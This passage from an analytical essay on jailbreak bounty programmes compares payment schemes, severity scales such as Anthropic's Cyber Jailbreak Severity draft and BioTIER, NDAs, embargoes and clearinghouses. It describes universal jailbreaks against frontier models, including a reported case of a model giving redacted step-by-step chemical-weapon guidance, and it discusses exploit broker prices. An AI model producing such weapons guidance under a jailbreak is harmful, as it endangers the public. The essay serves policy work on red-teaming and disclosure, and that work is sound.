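This argument works less well when there is only one buyer. Suppose a company would receive three reports a year at $50,000 each and four at $100,000 each. Its total bill would rise from $150,000 to $400,000 because it would have to pay the higher price for every report, so the fourth report would add $250,000. If the company expected to lose only $200,000 from the flaw in that report, it would keep the lower reward, even if the flaw threatened other people with $5 million of damage. The lower reward would be enough for the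 people who already take part, but too low to protect the public. These numbers are only an illustration and don't show how many more reports a higher reward would bring.

### Predictable payments and fewer disputes

With a fixed reward, researchers know before they start what they will earn if they succeed, and the company knows roughly what each success will cost. Under a harm-based reward, the finder would benefit from a high estimate of the damage and the company from a low one, and they would have to argue about it after the finder had handed over the method.

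Ordinary software bounties already produce disputes like this. Albergotti (2021), in *Apple’s bug bounty program prompts frustration in security community*, reported complaints that Apple did not always pay hackers what they believed it owed them. In 2025 Apple introduced "Target Flags", which let researchers prove objectively that some kinds of exploit work. The proof helps determine the award, and Apple pays once it has verified the report, without waiting for a fix. The set questions in a jailbreak bounty serve a similar purpose.

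A fixed amount settles how much a success earns, but people can still disagree about what counts as a success. In the February challenge, four entrants passed every question, and Anthropic still had to decide which of their methods were universal. The automated grader also made mistakes. Anthropic found that 0.26% of submissions would have had a different result if it had rerun the grader, though most of the affected entrants tried again.

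Offering one prize for meeting a single standard also gives people little reason to report anything that falls short of it. Simon Willison, who blogs about software and AI, was disappointed that Anthropic's first bounty required a universal jailbreak, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would also have exposed worrying gaps. In that trial, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months, and nobody earned the full $15,000.

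Anthropic later introduced smaller payments for partial success. Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the rewards for the least universal attacks, increased those for universal ones, and added a 5% bonus for each especially detailed answer. These changes fit Anthropic's belief that a weapons project would need dozens of answers, but they move the scheme away from paying for time, so two people who each spend 50 hours can earn very different amounts.

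Paying testers by the hour would reward slow work and, because testers report their own hours, encourage them to exaggerate. A fixed amount based on the work a typical search takes avoids both problems, because someone who finds a flaw in an afternoon earns the same as someone who spends a month on it.

### The side effects of very large rewards

The remaining arguments are about what could go wrong if companies paid millions. Moussouris has made several of them since 2018, when Microsoft announced rewards of up to $250,000 for new kinds of hardware flaw. She supports bounties but thinks very large ones can damage the workforce that keeps software secure.

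Moussouris's first concern is that defenders will leave their jobs. CyberScoop's *The bug bounty market has some flaws of its own* quotes her warning that if hunting bugs pays considerably more, "there will be nobody left to fix them". In Computer Weekly's *Bug bounties not a silver bullet, Katie Moussouris warns*, she says that employees could quit, wait only six months and collect a $250,000 reward, and that hiring managers were worried about losing staff. She wanted people with rare skills to work inside the companies, where they could prevent flaws in a product's basic design before it was sold.

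The security architect Alex Ionescu told CyberScoop that bounties in the United States would have to reach $500,000 to $1 million before highly skilled programmers were likely to reconsider employment. He said companies rarely pay the advertised maximum, and a hunter can work for months on a flaw that someone else reports first. He was more concerned about countries with lower wages, where a single bounty of $5,000 or $10,000 might equal a developer's annual salary.

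By Ionescu's figures, OpenAI's $50,000 reward is at most a tenth of what it would take to get skilled Americans to leave their jobs, and OpenAI could triple it without much risk that they would. In a lower-wage country, the same reward could already be worth five or more years' pay. The figures date from 2018, though, and the threshold for someone who works on AI safeguards is probably higher now.

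Moussouris also worries about a company's own developers. She told a US Senate hearing that excessive bounties give them perverse incentives, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers probe bug bounty payouts* (2018). TechTarget's *Moussouris*, an account of a talk she gave the same year, says developers may be tempted to add bugs to their own code or leave existing ones unfixed. Developers usually can't claim the bounty themselves, so they would need an outside partner. Moussouris said million-dollar rewards would likely increase the risk of collusion, raise prices for attackers who buy exploits, and make it harder to keep staff.

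An AI company could face the same problem. An employee might leave a gap in a classifier's training data, or notice a weakness and keep quiet about it, and then tip off a friend in the bounty programme. The employee could also leak the secret test questions. Few well-paid engineers would risk their careers for a share of $35,000, but some might for a share of $10 million. The company could reduce the risk by barring employees' associates from the programme and checking how each participant found the flaw, but a harm-based reward would make those checks much more important.

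Moussouris's warnings are mostly predictions based on incentives, and rewards have kept rising since she made them. Dark Reading's *Apple's New Bounty Program Has Huge Incentives, Big Risks* reports that Apple raised its maximum to $1.5 million, and Computer Weekly's *Why bug bounty schemes have not led to secure software* later put Apple's top awards at $2 million or more. A company that offers that much presumably thinks it can manage the side effects. So her warnings are a reason for caution about multimillion-dollar rewards, but a weak reason to keep a jailbreak bounty at $35,000.

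Tying payment to demonstrated harm also gives finders a reason to demonstrate more of it. Uber's bounty programme capped rewards at $10,000, but the company paid $100,000 to a hacker who had obtained 57 million records. Moussouris told Computer Weekly that the payment showed hackers they could negotiate a higher price by taking millions of records instead of a single example. Under a harm-based jailbreak bounty, a researcher who had already proved that a method worked would have a reason to extract more dangerous biology, because a more alarming result would earn more. Anthropic's bonus for detailed answers already creates a little of this incentive. A flat reward for passing a fixed set of questions gives the finder no reason to go beyond them.

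Large rewards could also draw more people into attacking biological safeguards. Some would learn skills they could use elsewhere, and others might join to get access to the model. Cunningham and colleagues excluded some accounts from their count because the users might have had purposes other than testing, and changed how they gave people access partly to prevent misuse. They don't say that anyone was seeking a weapon, and free use of an expensive model is a more ordinary motive. The company would still have more applicants to vet. TechTarget also reports Moussouris's warning that a new bounty programme can bring a rise in apparently malicious activity, which the company has to tell apart from real attacks.

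This objection is strongest against a public contest with a huge prize. OpenAI and Anthropic choose whom to admit, so they could raise the reward without admitting anyone they would now turn away. They would still have to vet more applicants they do not know, some of whom would have taken up the subject only for the money.

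## The case for paying by severity band

A company could also sort jailbreaks into severity bands and set a fixed reward for each band, without estimating deaths or dollars. OpenAI already uses severity to set base rewards for ordinary software flaws. The argument for this middle position is that experts can usually tell a grave biological jailbreak from a trivial one, even when they can't estimate how much harm either would do. Bands would also provide smaller payments for partial successes.

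Paying by severity band depends on a scoring guide that raters can apply consistently. AI developers have only begun to write one for jailbreaks, and the fullest draft covers cyberattacks, not biology.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity draft

The draft followed a dispute about how serious one jailbreak was. In June 2026, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, within days of its release. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that Anthropic called the flaw "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", while the administration stressed that a highly credible partner had reported it. It also reports that the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and that Anthropic then withdrew it for everyone.

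Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale when the model returned. *Redeploying Fable 5* names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the companies helping to develop it. The scale is meant to let developers and governments describe a jailbreak in the same terms, not to set payments. Anthropic's page still called the scale an early draft in late November 2026, and the company doesn't appear to have published a later version.

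A rater scores each jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. The top score of 4 goes to output that matches a domain expert's work or greatly speeds it up, with severe consequences if misused.
- Breadth is how many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
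- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models a person needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public one earns full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

The rater adds up the four scores, and the total places the jailbreak in one of five levels, from CJS-0 (Informational) to CJS-4 (Critical). If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

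The rubric total sets the minimum level. Anthropic may raise the level if the rubric seems to understate the danger, for example because no fix is likely soon or because the jailbreak would be more dangerous combined with other open flaws.

Adding scores is consistent with the formula for W, which multiplies its terms, if each point stands for a fixed multiple of danger. If each point tripled the danger, for example, a jailbreak that scored two points higher on breadth and one point higher on discoverability would be 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as dangerous. Anthropic describes the scale as logarithmic in spirit, which fits this reading, although it doesn't claim that a point on one axis equals a point on another.

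A jailbreak's severity can still differ from the value of reporting it. If engineers can't fix a jailbreak soon, Anthropic may raise its severity level, yet a report that nobody can act on prevents less harm. Discoverability would cause a bigger problem in a bounty. A specialist who spent months finding a method and told only the company would score 0 on that axis, while someone who reported a method already circulating online would get the maximum score. If payment depended on the total score, a finder could earn more by leaking the method before reporting it. A company that wanted to pay by severity would have to leave discoverability out or refuse to pay anyone who had published the method.

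### How the Log4Shell example works

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021 would have been severe, assuming no other tool or model could have found it then. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would give an attacker no capability gain and would be CJS-0.

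This is the right way to measure u, the attacker's improved chance of success. It would also encourage prompt reporting, because a researcher who held on to a jailbreak would risk a lower payment as other tools caught up. That risk would partly offset the incentive to wait for a more dangerous model.

One weakness of paying by severity band is that a serious failure of the safeguards can produce a harmless result. The technique that extracts Log4Shell today might, when used on next year's model, extract something no other tool can find. A company that paid nothing for CJS-0 findings could miss that warning, so companies would be wise to pay a small sum for any new technique, even if its first output is harmless.

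### What is missing for biology

The CJS draft would have to be adapted for biology because its rubric covers scanners, vulnerabilities and exploit frameworks. A biological version would need experts to decide what counts as a gain over textbooks, journals and other models.

Anthropic also treats the two fields differently, which leaves no working example of payment by published band. Researchers can look up how Anthropic would rank a cyber jailbreak, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave note in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that its new cyber jailbreak programme pays nothing for reports. Its biology programme pays on the sliding scale described earlier, but Anthropic keeps that grading rubric internal, so researchers can't look up how it would rank a biological jailbreak that could earn $35,000.

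Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish a rubric that draws on existing standards, and they mention BioTIER as an example. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, present it as a test of whether models refuse the right biological questions. Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts, and each prompt needed unanimous approval through three rounds of review. The prompts fall into three sets:

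| Set | Prompts | What a model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Refuse all general users |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Refuse the public, but answer verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Always answer |

BioTIER ranks questions and grades models, but it doesn't grade jailbreaks. Marshall and colleagues put each prompt directly to 52 models, ten times each, and recorded whether the model gave a substantive answer, but didn't assess the answer's accuracy or how much it would help an attacker. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* lists jailbreak testing and scoring answer quality as future work.

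The three sets could still supply part of a severity scale. A jailbreak that got a model to answer questions from the Catastrophe Avoidance set would rank above one that worked only on dual-use research questions, and a rater could measure a jailbreak's breadth by counting the questions it got the model to answer.

Capability gain would be much harder to score. Without any jailbreak, DeepSeek-V3.1, the least cautious model in the study, answered 379 of the 398 prompts that it should have refused. If Anthropic applied the logic of its Log4Shell example strictly, a jailbreak that made Claude answer those questions might have no capability gain, which would go too far because a willing model may give wrong or useless answers. The gain is the difference in quality between Claude's answers and those of the best model that answers freely, and BioTIER doesn't measure that difference.

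That difference may also shrink quickly. SecureBio estimates that the most capable closed models are about four months ahead of open-weight ones, whose files anyone can download and run. If the same lag applies to dangerous biology, a jailbreak that belonged in the top band in January could belong in a lower one by summer, even if nobody had fixed it.

Safeguards also change over time. When Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four models in July 2026, weeks after the first run, GPT-5.5's rate of correct refusals had fallen from 67% to 52%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's had risen from 46% to 74%. A severity band would therefore be meaningful only if the rater recorded the date and the exact version of the system.

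CNAS proposes a different scale that would suit biology better, because none of its axes is specific to cyberattacks. It would judge a jailbreak on universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Depth is whether the method keeps working for only one exchange, through a longer conversation, or through a long task the model carries out by itself. Unlocks are how dangerous the extracted material is and whether people could get it elsewhere, and diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the method. The criteria are good, but CNAS doesn't give point scores or cut-offs, so two raters couldn't yet apply the scale separately and compare their results.

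Sudarshan and Righetti's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (2026) finds that there is also no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work. It recommends that companies report in a standard form how easily people can bypass their safeguards and how the models perform once someone has. Those two measurements would supply much of what a biological severity scale needs.

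### An illustrative pay scale

Suppose a company adopted five bands for biology, paid $1,000 for a Low finding, and multiplied the payment by five at each step. The table shows what a finder would receive and how an error of one band would change the payment.

| Correct band | Correct payment | Graded one band too low | Graded one band too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | $0 | – | $1,000 |
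| Low | $1,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
| Medium | $5,000 | $1,000 | $25,000 |
| High | $25,000 | $5,000 | $125,000 |
| Critical | $125,000 | $25,000 | – |

The scale is easier for the company to apply than a harm-based reward would be, because the company only has to decide whether a jailbreak is High or Critical, not whether it threatens $5 million or $50 million of damage.

But the bands set only the ratios between payments. If the company started at $400, the top payment would be $50,000, the same as OpenAI's current reward. If it started at $10,000, the top payment would be $1.25 million. A severity score doesn't help the company choose between these, so it would still need to estimate either harm or effort to set the starting figure. Someone who thinks $50,000 is far too little for the worst jailbreaks would also object to a scale that topped out there.

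An error of one band is also expensive. A finder whose Critical jailbreak the company grades as High loses $100,000, or 80% of the payment. Errors in the other direction cost the company more than it saves on the low ones. Suppose it grades High findings correctly 80% of the time, one band too low 10% of the time and one band too high 10% of the time. Its average payment for a High finding is:

0.1 × $5,000 + 0.8 × $25,000 + 0.1 × $125,000 = $33,000

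That is 32% more than the correct amount, even though the errors are equally common in both directions. If payments only doubled at each step, the same errors would add 5%. A gentler scale therefore reduces overpayment when grading is unreliable, but it is closer to a flat reward and ties payment less closely to severity, which was the reason for using bands.

### Who decides the band

Developers grade reports about their own models. Under severity bands, as with harm-based rewards, they would save money by grading low, while finders would gain from a high grade. Developers also have motives besides saving money. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers like to advertise how well their models withstand outside attacks, so confirming a universal jailbreak hurts their reputation. A file marked "Critical" would also be the kind of written record of a model's risks that, according to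 legal scholars they cite, could later help victims prove negligence.

Finders can choose which outputs to submit. A method that produces one alarming answer and 20 useless ones looks much more dangerous if the company sees only the alarming one. The CJS draft reduces this problem by lowering capability gain when an attacker would need expertise to pick out the good answers, but a rater has to repeat the attack several times to learn whether that expertise is needed.

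The evidence that developers grade severity too low is mostly personal experience. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release, and he and Barton-Cooper write that the companies listen but dispute severity. They don't count how often this happens or show that the companies were wrong. Anthropic's February 2025 contest is evidence against the claim, since the company paid all four successful entrants, including two who hadn't met its criteria for a universal jailbreak. But that contest was public, and everyone could see who had passed. A company has more room to be strict in a private programme with an unpublished rubric.

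Anthropic's rule that a level can go up but not down would only partly protect finders. It stops a manager from lowering the level set by the total points, but the company's own staff still award those points. If money depended on the result, they could lower the level by scoring each axis slightly lower.

Even raters with nothing to gain can disagree. Software companies commonly use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public standard that turns a rater's answers about a flaw into a score from 0 to 10. Under version 3.1, a flaw scores 9.8 (Critical) if anyone on the internet can easily use it to take full control of a program without an account. If a rater decides that the attack also requires a victim to do something, such as click a link, the score falls to 8.8 (High). On the pay scale above, that one answer lowers the reward by $100,000. This example doesn't show how often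 raters disagree.

People rating jailbreaks would have less evidence to work from than people using CVSS, because the CVSS questions are mostly about how a program behaves, which an engineer can check. The Fable 5 dispute suggests how much two parties can disagree without an agreed scale, although Anthropic and the government also had different evidence and interests.

Graders agree much more often when the question is narrow. Marshall and colleagues used three AI models to judge whether each answer contained what the prompt had asked for, and all three agreed about 96% of the time. A severity scale would be more reliable if it used yes-or-no judgements like this wherever possible, for example by counting how many test questions a method unlocked, instead of general impressions of danger. However, the things that can be counted may not be the ones that matter most. Deciding whether the answers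 would help an expert still takes judgement.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose two main checks on the developer. First, it should publish a rubric detailed enough for an outside specialist to tell whether a jailbreak qualifies as severe. Second, a finder who disagrees with the grade should be able to appeal to an independent expert. If the developer overrules that expert, its leaders should have to sign off on the decision, and the case should appear in published statistics. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would eventually hand grading to an independent clearinghouse. CNAS would assign it to two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, which would also reproduce each attack and test it on other companies' models.

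A public rubric for biology would carry some of the same risk as publishing the test questions. BioTIER partly addresses this risk. Marshall and colleagues published their categories, methods and results, but they release the prompts only to people they approve. They also withheld the name of one theme on which most of the 52 models tested answered every question. A company could similarly publish its axes and cut-offs but keep its test questions secret.

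Independent appeals would be hard to arrange. The specialists who could hear them often work with the same companies. Several AI firms also helped fund BioTIER's development, though Marshall and colleagues state that funders had no part in designing or reviewing it. An appeal would also mean showing a working jailbreak and its most dangerous answers to at least one more person.

Published statistics would be slow to show a pattern of low grading, because universal jailbreaks are rare. If a programme confirmed two or three a year and the finder of one appealed against its grade, the pattern could take many years to emerge.

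## The case that secrecy and access matter more than the amount

Whatever reward a company offers, it learns nothing from a finder who can't reach it or won't accept its terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this is the main fault in the present system. In their August 2026 essay, they argue that most developers offer no way to report a jailbreak, and that the two companies that pay for reports demand very broad NDAs. A finder who signs one may not be free to warn other companies whose models have the same flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object that developers grade the reports themselves. They want companies to pay finders but don't say how much.

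### Who accepts reports

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared seven developers and listed only Anthropic as paying for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI opened its first biological bounty the same month. A year later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Anthropic and OpenAI were still the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws or have no such programme.

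SpaceXAI tells people to email its safety team instead. In October 2025, when the company was still xAI, Barton-Cooper emailed the team about a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of the model's answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a highly destructive chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that companies sometimes ignore such reports because they fear lawsuits. That is a guess, and someone at xAI may have read the email and fixed the flaw without writing back. But a finder who hears nothing can't tell whether that happened, and has little reason to spend weeks on another report.

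The essay overstates one point, that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to report a CBRN jailbreak to developers. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) links to a form for reporting universal jailbreaks that draw out information on biological threats, and mentions neither payment nor an NDA. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, the form launched in 2025 with a specific biological question that the model had to answer for a report to count. A chemical jailbreak like Barton-Cooper's wouldn't clearly fit the form, though.

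Many researchers who look for AI flaws also don't know about the existing options for reporting them, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found this in *FLARE-AI*, for which they consulted 49 experts on reporting such flaws.

Cautious researchers might also keep quiet for legal reasons. Testing a model for harmful answers breaks the developer's usage policy. Many companies promise not to take legal action against people who look for security flaws in good faith, but the promise may not cover jailbreaks if the company excludes them from its security programme.

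### What an NDA costs the finder

OpenAI's and Anthropic's NDAs cover almost everything a participant learns or finds. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Moussouris, who asks why a researcher would accept such terms "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", given that the company may pay nothing. She told TechTarget (2021) that more and more researchers were entering such agreements "under false pretenses". That charge doesn't fit either company, since both tell applicants about the NDA in their published terms.

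An applicant can still find the terms too expensive. Someone who publishes a serious jailbreak may gain citations, job offers or clients, and she gives these up when she signs. The company has to make up the difference:

cash needed with an NDA = cash needed without one + value of publishing

The researcher in the earlier example, with her one-in-five chance of success, needed a prize of $37,500 to break even. If publishing a successful jailbreak were worth $20,000 to her, a programme without an NDA could attract her with $17,500, while one with an NDA would have to offer the full $37,500.

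The NDA also covers her failed attempts. Suppose writing up each unsuccessful search would be worth $1,000 to her. She expects four failures for every success, so the open programme could lower its prize by another $4,000, to $13,500, and still attract her. The secret programme would then have to pay $24,000 more than the open one to do the same.

These numbers are only an illustration, and the value of publishing varies widely from person to person. A doctoral student who needs papers might turn down any sum the companies now offer, while someone who works under a pseudonym might not care about publishing. A company could also cheaply restore part of that value by letting winners announce that they had won.

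Secrecy and money are partly interchangeable, so looser confidentiality terms would have a similar effect to a larger reward. People who think $35,000 is too low can also argue that it has to pay for silence as well as labour, which is a better argument than pointing to the company's revenue.

An NDA also keeps the finder from using the threat of publication to press for a repair. Jonathan Leitschuh found a severe flaw in the Mac version of the video-calling app Zoom. According to an investigation by the magazine CSO, reposted on dotat.at, Zoom offered him a bounty on condition that he sign an NDA. He refused, gave the company 90 days to fix the flaw, and published when it didn't. ProPrivacy's *dark side of bug bountys* reports that Zoom agreed to remove the component responsible only after a public backlash. If Leitschuh had taken the money, Zoom would have been under much less pressure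 to act.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote one forum user who works in the area and thought that signing an NDA was "a lot to ask", but nobody seems to have counted how many people refuse jailbreak bounties for this reason.

### A flaw in several companies' models

A larger reward can compensate the finder for her silence, but it doesn't protect the people her silence leaves exposed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that neither company's NDA clearly allows a participant to report the same jailbreak to a second developer, and that the agreements prevent participants from telling governments.

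Suppose one method works on four companies' models and the finder reports it to only one of the companies. An attacker who doesn't mind which model he uses will switch to another. Even if the company paid $50,000 for the report, it would remove almost none of the risk, so r in the earlier formula would be close to zero. If all four companies blocked the method, r could be much higher.

It is unclear how often jailbreaks transfer like this. Longpre and colleagues write that researchers several times brought them flaws affecting more than one developer, and that they found little evidence of developers sharing reports with competitors. But a finder's NDA doesn't have to stop the company from warning other developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an agreement under which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other members can exchange such information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave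 want members to use the agreement heavily and publish how much they use it.

Anthropic already accepts looser terms for cyber jailbreaks. Anyone can report one to Anthropic without signing an NDA, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference from biology to the pressure on Anthropic after the US government intervened over Fable 5. A better reason may be that a software owner can fix a flaw that a model reveals, but nobody can undo the release of a dangerous biological recipe. That is a good reason to keep a model's answers secret forever, but a weaker reason to stop a researcher from ever saying that the safeguards failed.

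### Secrecy with a time limit

The companies' basic reason for secrecy is sound. If a researcher publishes a working jailbreak before the developer has blocked it, anyone who reads about it can use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that posting a powerful jailbreak on social media is unsafe.

They propose an embargo, a limited period in which the finder stays quiet while the company works on a fix. The finder could still warn governments and other affected developers right away. Once the company fixed the flaw or the embargo expired, she could describe the work in general terms, but full prompts and harmful answers would remain secret. For ordinary security flaws, MIT's *Vulnerability Disclosure Research Law SLIC*, a set of teaching slides, gives the usual period as 90 to 180 days or more. In *Everything Old Is New Again*, the lawyer Kendra Albert goes further and calls on companies and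 bounty platforms to ban agreements that require non-disclosure.

Google is moving towards more openness for its conventional bounties. *Expanding Transparency* announces that the company will automatically publish reports submitted from 1 December 2026 that earn $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after the fix. Under the same rule, a jailbreak that earned the top reward from Anthropic or OpenAI would become public.

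A deadline is harder to set for jailbreaks. If the embargo ends before the developer fixes the jailbreak, even a general description could help attackers find it. Without a deadline, a company could keep the finder quiet for years by never finishing the fix. The embargo therefore works best if developers can fix jailbreaks within a few months, which Google doubts.

### Google's case against jailbreak bounties

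Google has excluded jailbreaks from its AI bounties since it began offering them in 2023. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives three reasons. A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person using it, which makes its impact on users hard to assess. Duplicate reports are hard to identify, which matters because Google pays only the first person to report a flaw. And any model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks, so fixing them all may be impossible.

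Google kept the exclusion when it launched a dedicated AI bounty in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes the company as saying that a reward programme isn't "the right format" for problems with a model's content. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Google executives Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) ask people to use the feedback buttons inside Google's products instead. Feedback sent this way includes the model version and context, which Google's staff need for what Kotsovinos and Flynn call "long-term, model-wide safety training". Barton-Cooper and Gleave similarly quote Google as saying that fixes require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts".

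Google's first reason makes sense when someone coaxes a rude joke out of a chatbot, but not for biological weapons, because most victims of an attack would never have seen the conversation. Duplicates are a real problem, but OpenAI and Anthropic have still run bounties, helped by preset questions and a limited number of participants.

The third reason is harder to answer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after the developer has seen only a few examples. But some of their own evidence supports Google's argument. Research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using combinations of simple public techniques. A handful of reports might be enough if most of these jailbreaks belonged to a few classes, but paying for them individually would be hopeless if each needed its own fix.

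Cunningham and colleagues found that newer classifiers took longer to beat, which suggests that developers can make universal jailbreaks scarcer. Their result doesn't show how much of that improvement came from bounty reports, so I think this part of the dispute remains unresolved.

Google's alternative to a bounty, reporting jailbreaks through its feedback tools, is much weaker than its objection to one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the tools and found that a user can mark an answer as unsafe but can't explain the method that produced it. Nobody confirms receipt. Google has a separate form for unlawful content, where it warns that it may take no action. Even if Google is right that jailbreaks don't suit a bounty, it still needs a proper channel for reporting them. In 2024 it said it planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, which would pay for their work rather than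 for each flaw.

### A clearinghouse with a shared fund

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive jailbreak reports for all the developers. Their model is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has passed reports of software flaws to the affected companies since 1988.

A finder would prove her identity and submit her report once. The clearinghouse would grade it, then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. When the embargo ended, the clearinghouse would help her publish and would pay her from a fund financed by the participating companies. It would also publish figures on how often people found jailbreaks in each model, how serious they were, and how long the fixes took.

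The shared fund, rather than each company, would decide what a report is worth. Companies now set their own rewards and have little commercial reason to include what a report would save their competitors. Suppose a flaw affects four companies, a report is worth $40,000 to each, and a finder would need $100,000 to look for it. No single company would pay enough, but together they could offer up to $160,000. The fund would ease the problem Trout identified, that competitors benefit from safety work only one of them pays for. Rewards still wouldn't reflect most of the harm to the public unless a government also contributed to the fund.

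Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say who would set the rewards or how the companies would split the cost. If the companies agreed on prices together, finders would have only one buyer, which might pay less than OpenAI does now. Equal contributions would make companies with strong safeguards pay for flaws in less protected models. Charging each company for its own flaws would give the companies with the worst safeguards a reason not to join. Those companies might also expect free warnings, since the clearinghouse could hardly withhold news of a dangerous flaw.

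An open channel would also attract useless reports. Google receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as it did in 2023, and it links the change to researchers' use of AI. It stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities under its open-source bug bounty because of a surge of invalid, AI-generated submissions, according to Markovic's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) reports that the Internet Bug Bounty also paused submissions because of AI-generated reports.

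Jailbreak reports might be easier to filter because the clearinghouse could automatically run each method against a set of test questions, though it would need access to every developer's models. It would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks, and Longpre and colleagues warn that any central store of unfixed flaws could become a target for attackers.

### FLARE-AI

Longpre and colleagues have built FLARE-AI, an open-source form that could do the clearinghouse's first job, getting a report to everyone who needs it. The form, released in July 2026, can send one report to many recipients, including CERT/CC.

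FLARE-AI's designers first compared 12 existing reporting systems. The forms ranged from seven fields to 53, and only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports. FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. It then shows only the relevant questions, and just six fields are compulsory. The user can download the finished report and send it privately, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, government agencies and databases. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central copy, which reduces the risk of theft.

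OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the tool's design, and several partner organisations have committed to connecting their systems to it. But participation is voluntary, and Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes. The tool creates and delivers reports, so somebody else would still have to grade them and pay the finders.

Someone in Barton-Cooper's position could use FLARE-AI to alert several developers and CERT/CC at once instead of relying on one company's inbox. A finder who had signed a bounty NDA might breach it by doing so.

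## Whether jailbreaks have a black market like software exploits

Software exploits can sell for $500,000. There is far less evidence of a trade in biological jailbreaks, and most buyers would have cheaper ways to get the same help. Still, a finder who rejects a company's terms might sell her jailbreak to someone else. If she could get $500,000 for it, a $50,000 bounty would protect the public only as long as she was honest, and companies would have a reason to raise rewards that didn't require them to estimate the harm.

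### Who buys software exploits

Someone who finds a serious flaw in the iPhone can report it to Apple for a bounty or sell it to the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which buys flaws in many companies' products and passes them to those companies to fix. She can also offer it to an exploit broker, a firm that buys exploits and resells them, mostly to governments that want to break into phones and computers. Brokers are most interested in zero-days, flaws the vendor doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed.

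Brokers pay more than ZDI because their customers can use an exploit for as long as it stays secret. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* (2026) compares prices for exploits that take full control of a phone. ZDI's hacking contests offer $150,000 to $250,000, while Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, advertises $5 million to $7 million, roughly 20 to 40 times as much. The comparison is rough, because TrendAI runs ZDI and notes that contest prizes aren't its standard prices. Many finders still sell to ZDI despite its lower prices, and it has bought thousands of flaws since 2005. A jailbreak bounty probably wouldn't have to match black-market prices to attract most reports either.

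### Advertised prices

Some brokers publish their offers to attract sellers. TrendAI reproduces much of Crowdfense's price list, and SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* adds Crowdfense's highest offer. The prices offered by Operation Zero, a Russian broker, come from SecurityWeek's *Russian Firm Offers $4 Million for Telegram Exploits* and CyberInsider. The largest figure in the table comes from Red Hot Cyber's *$20 million in zero-day exploits from broker Advanced Security Solutions* (2025). A "zero-click" exploit works without the victim doing anything.

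| Buyer | What it wants | Advertised price | Date of offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Zero-click takeover of an Apple device | $2 million, or over $5 million with bonuses | From November 2025 |
| Crowdfense | Zero-click takeover of a phone by text message | Up to $9 million | 2024 |
| Crowdfense | Zero-click takeover of an iPhone through iMessage | $5–7 million | 2024 |
| Crowdfense | Remote control of a Cisco or Fortinet device | $100,000 | 2024 |
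| Crowdfense | Remote control of a D-Link or Netgear router | $50,000 | 2024 |
| Operation Zero | Full takeover through the messaging app Telegram | Up to $4 million | March 2025 |
| Operation Zero | Takeover of an Android phone | Up to $2.5 million | March 2025 |
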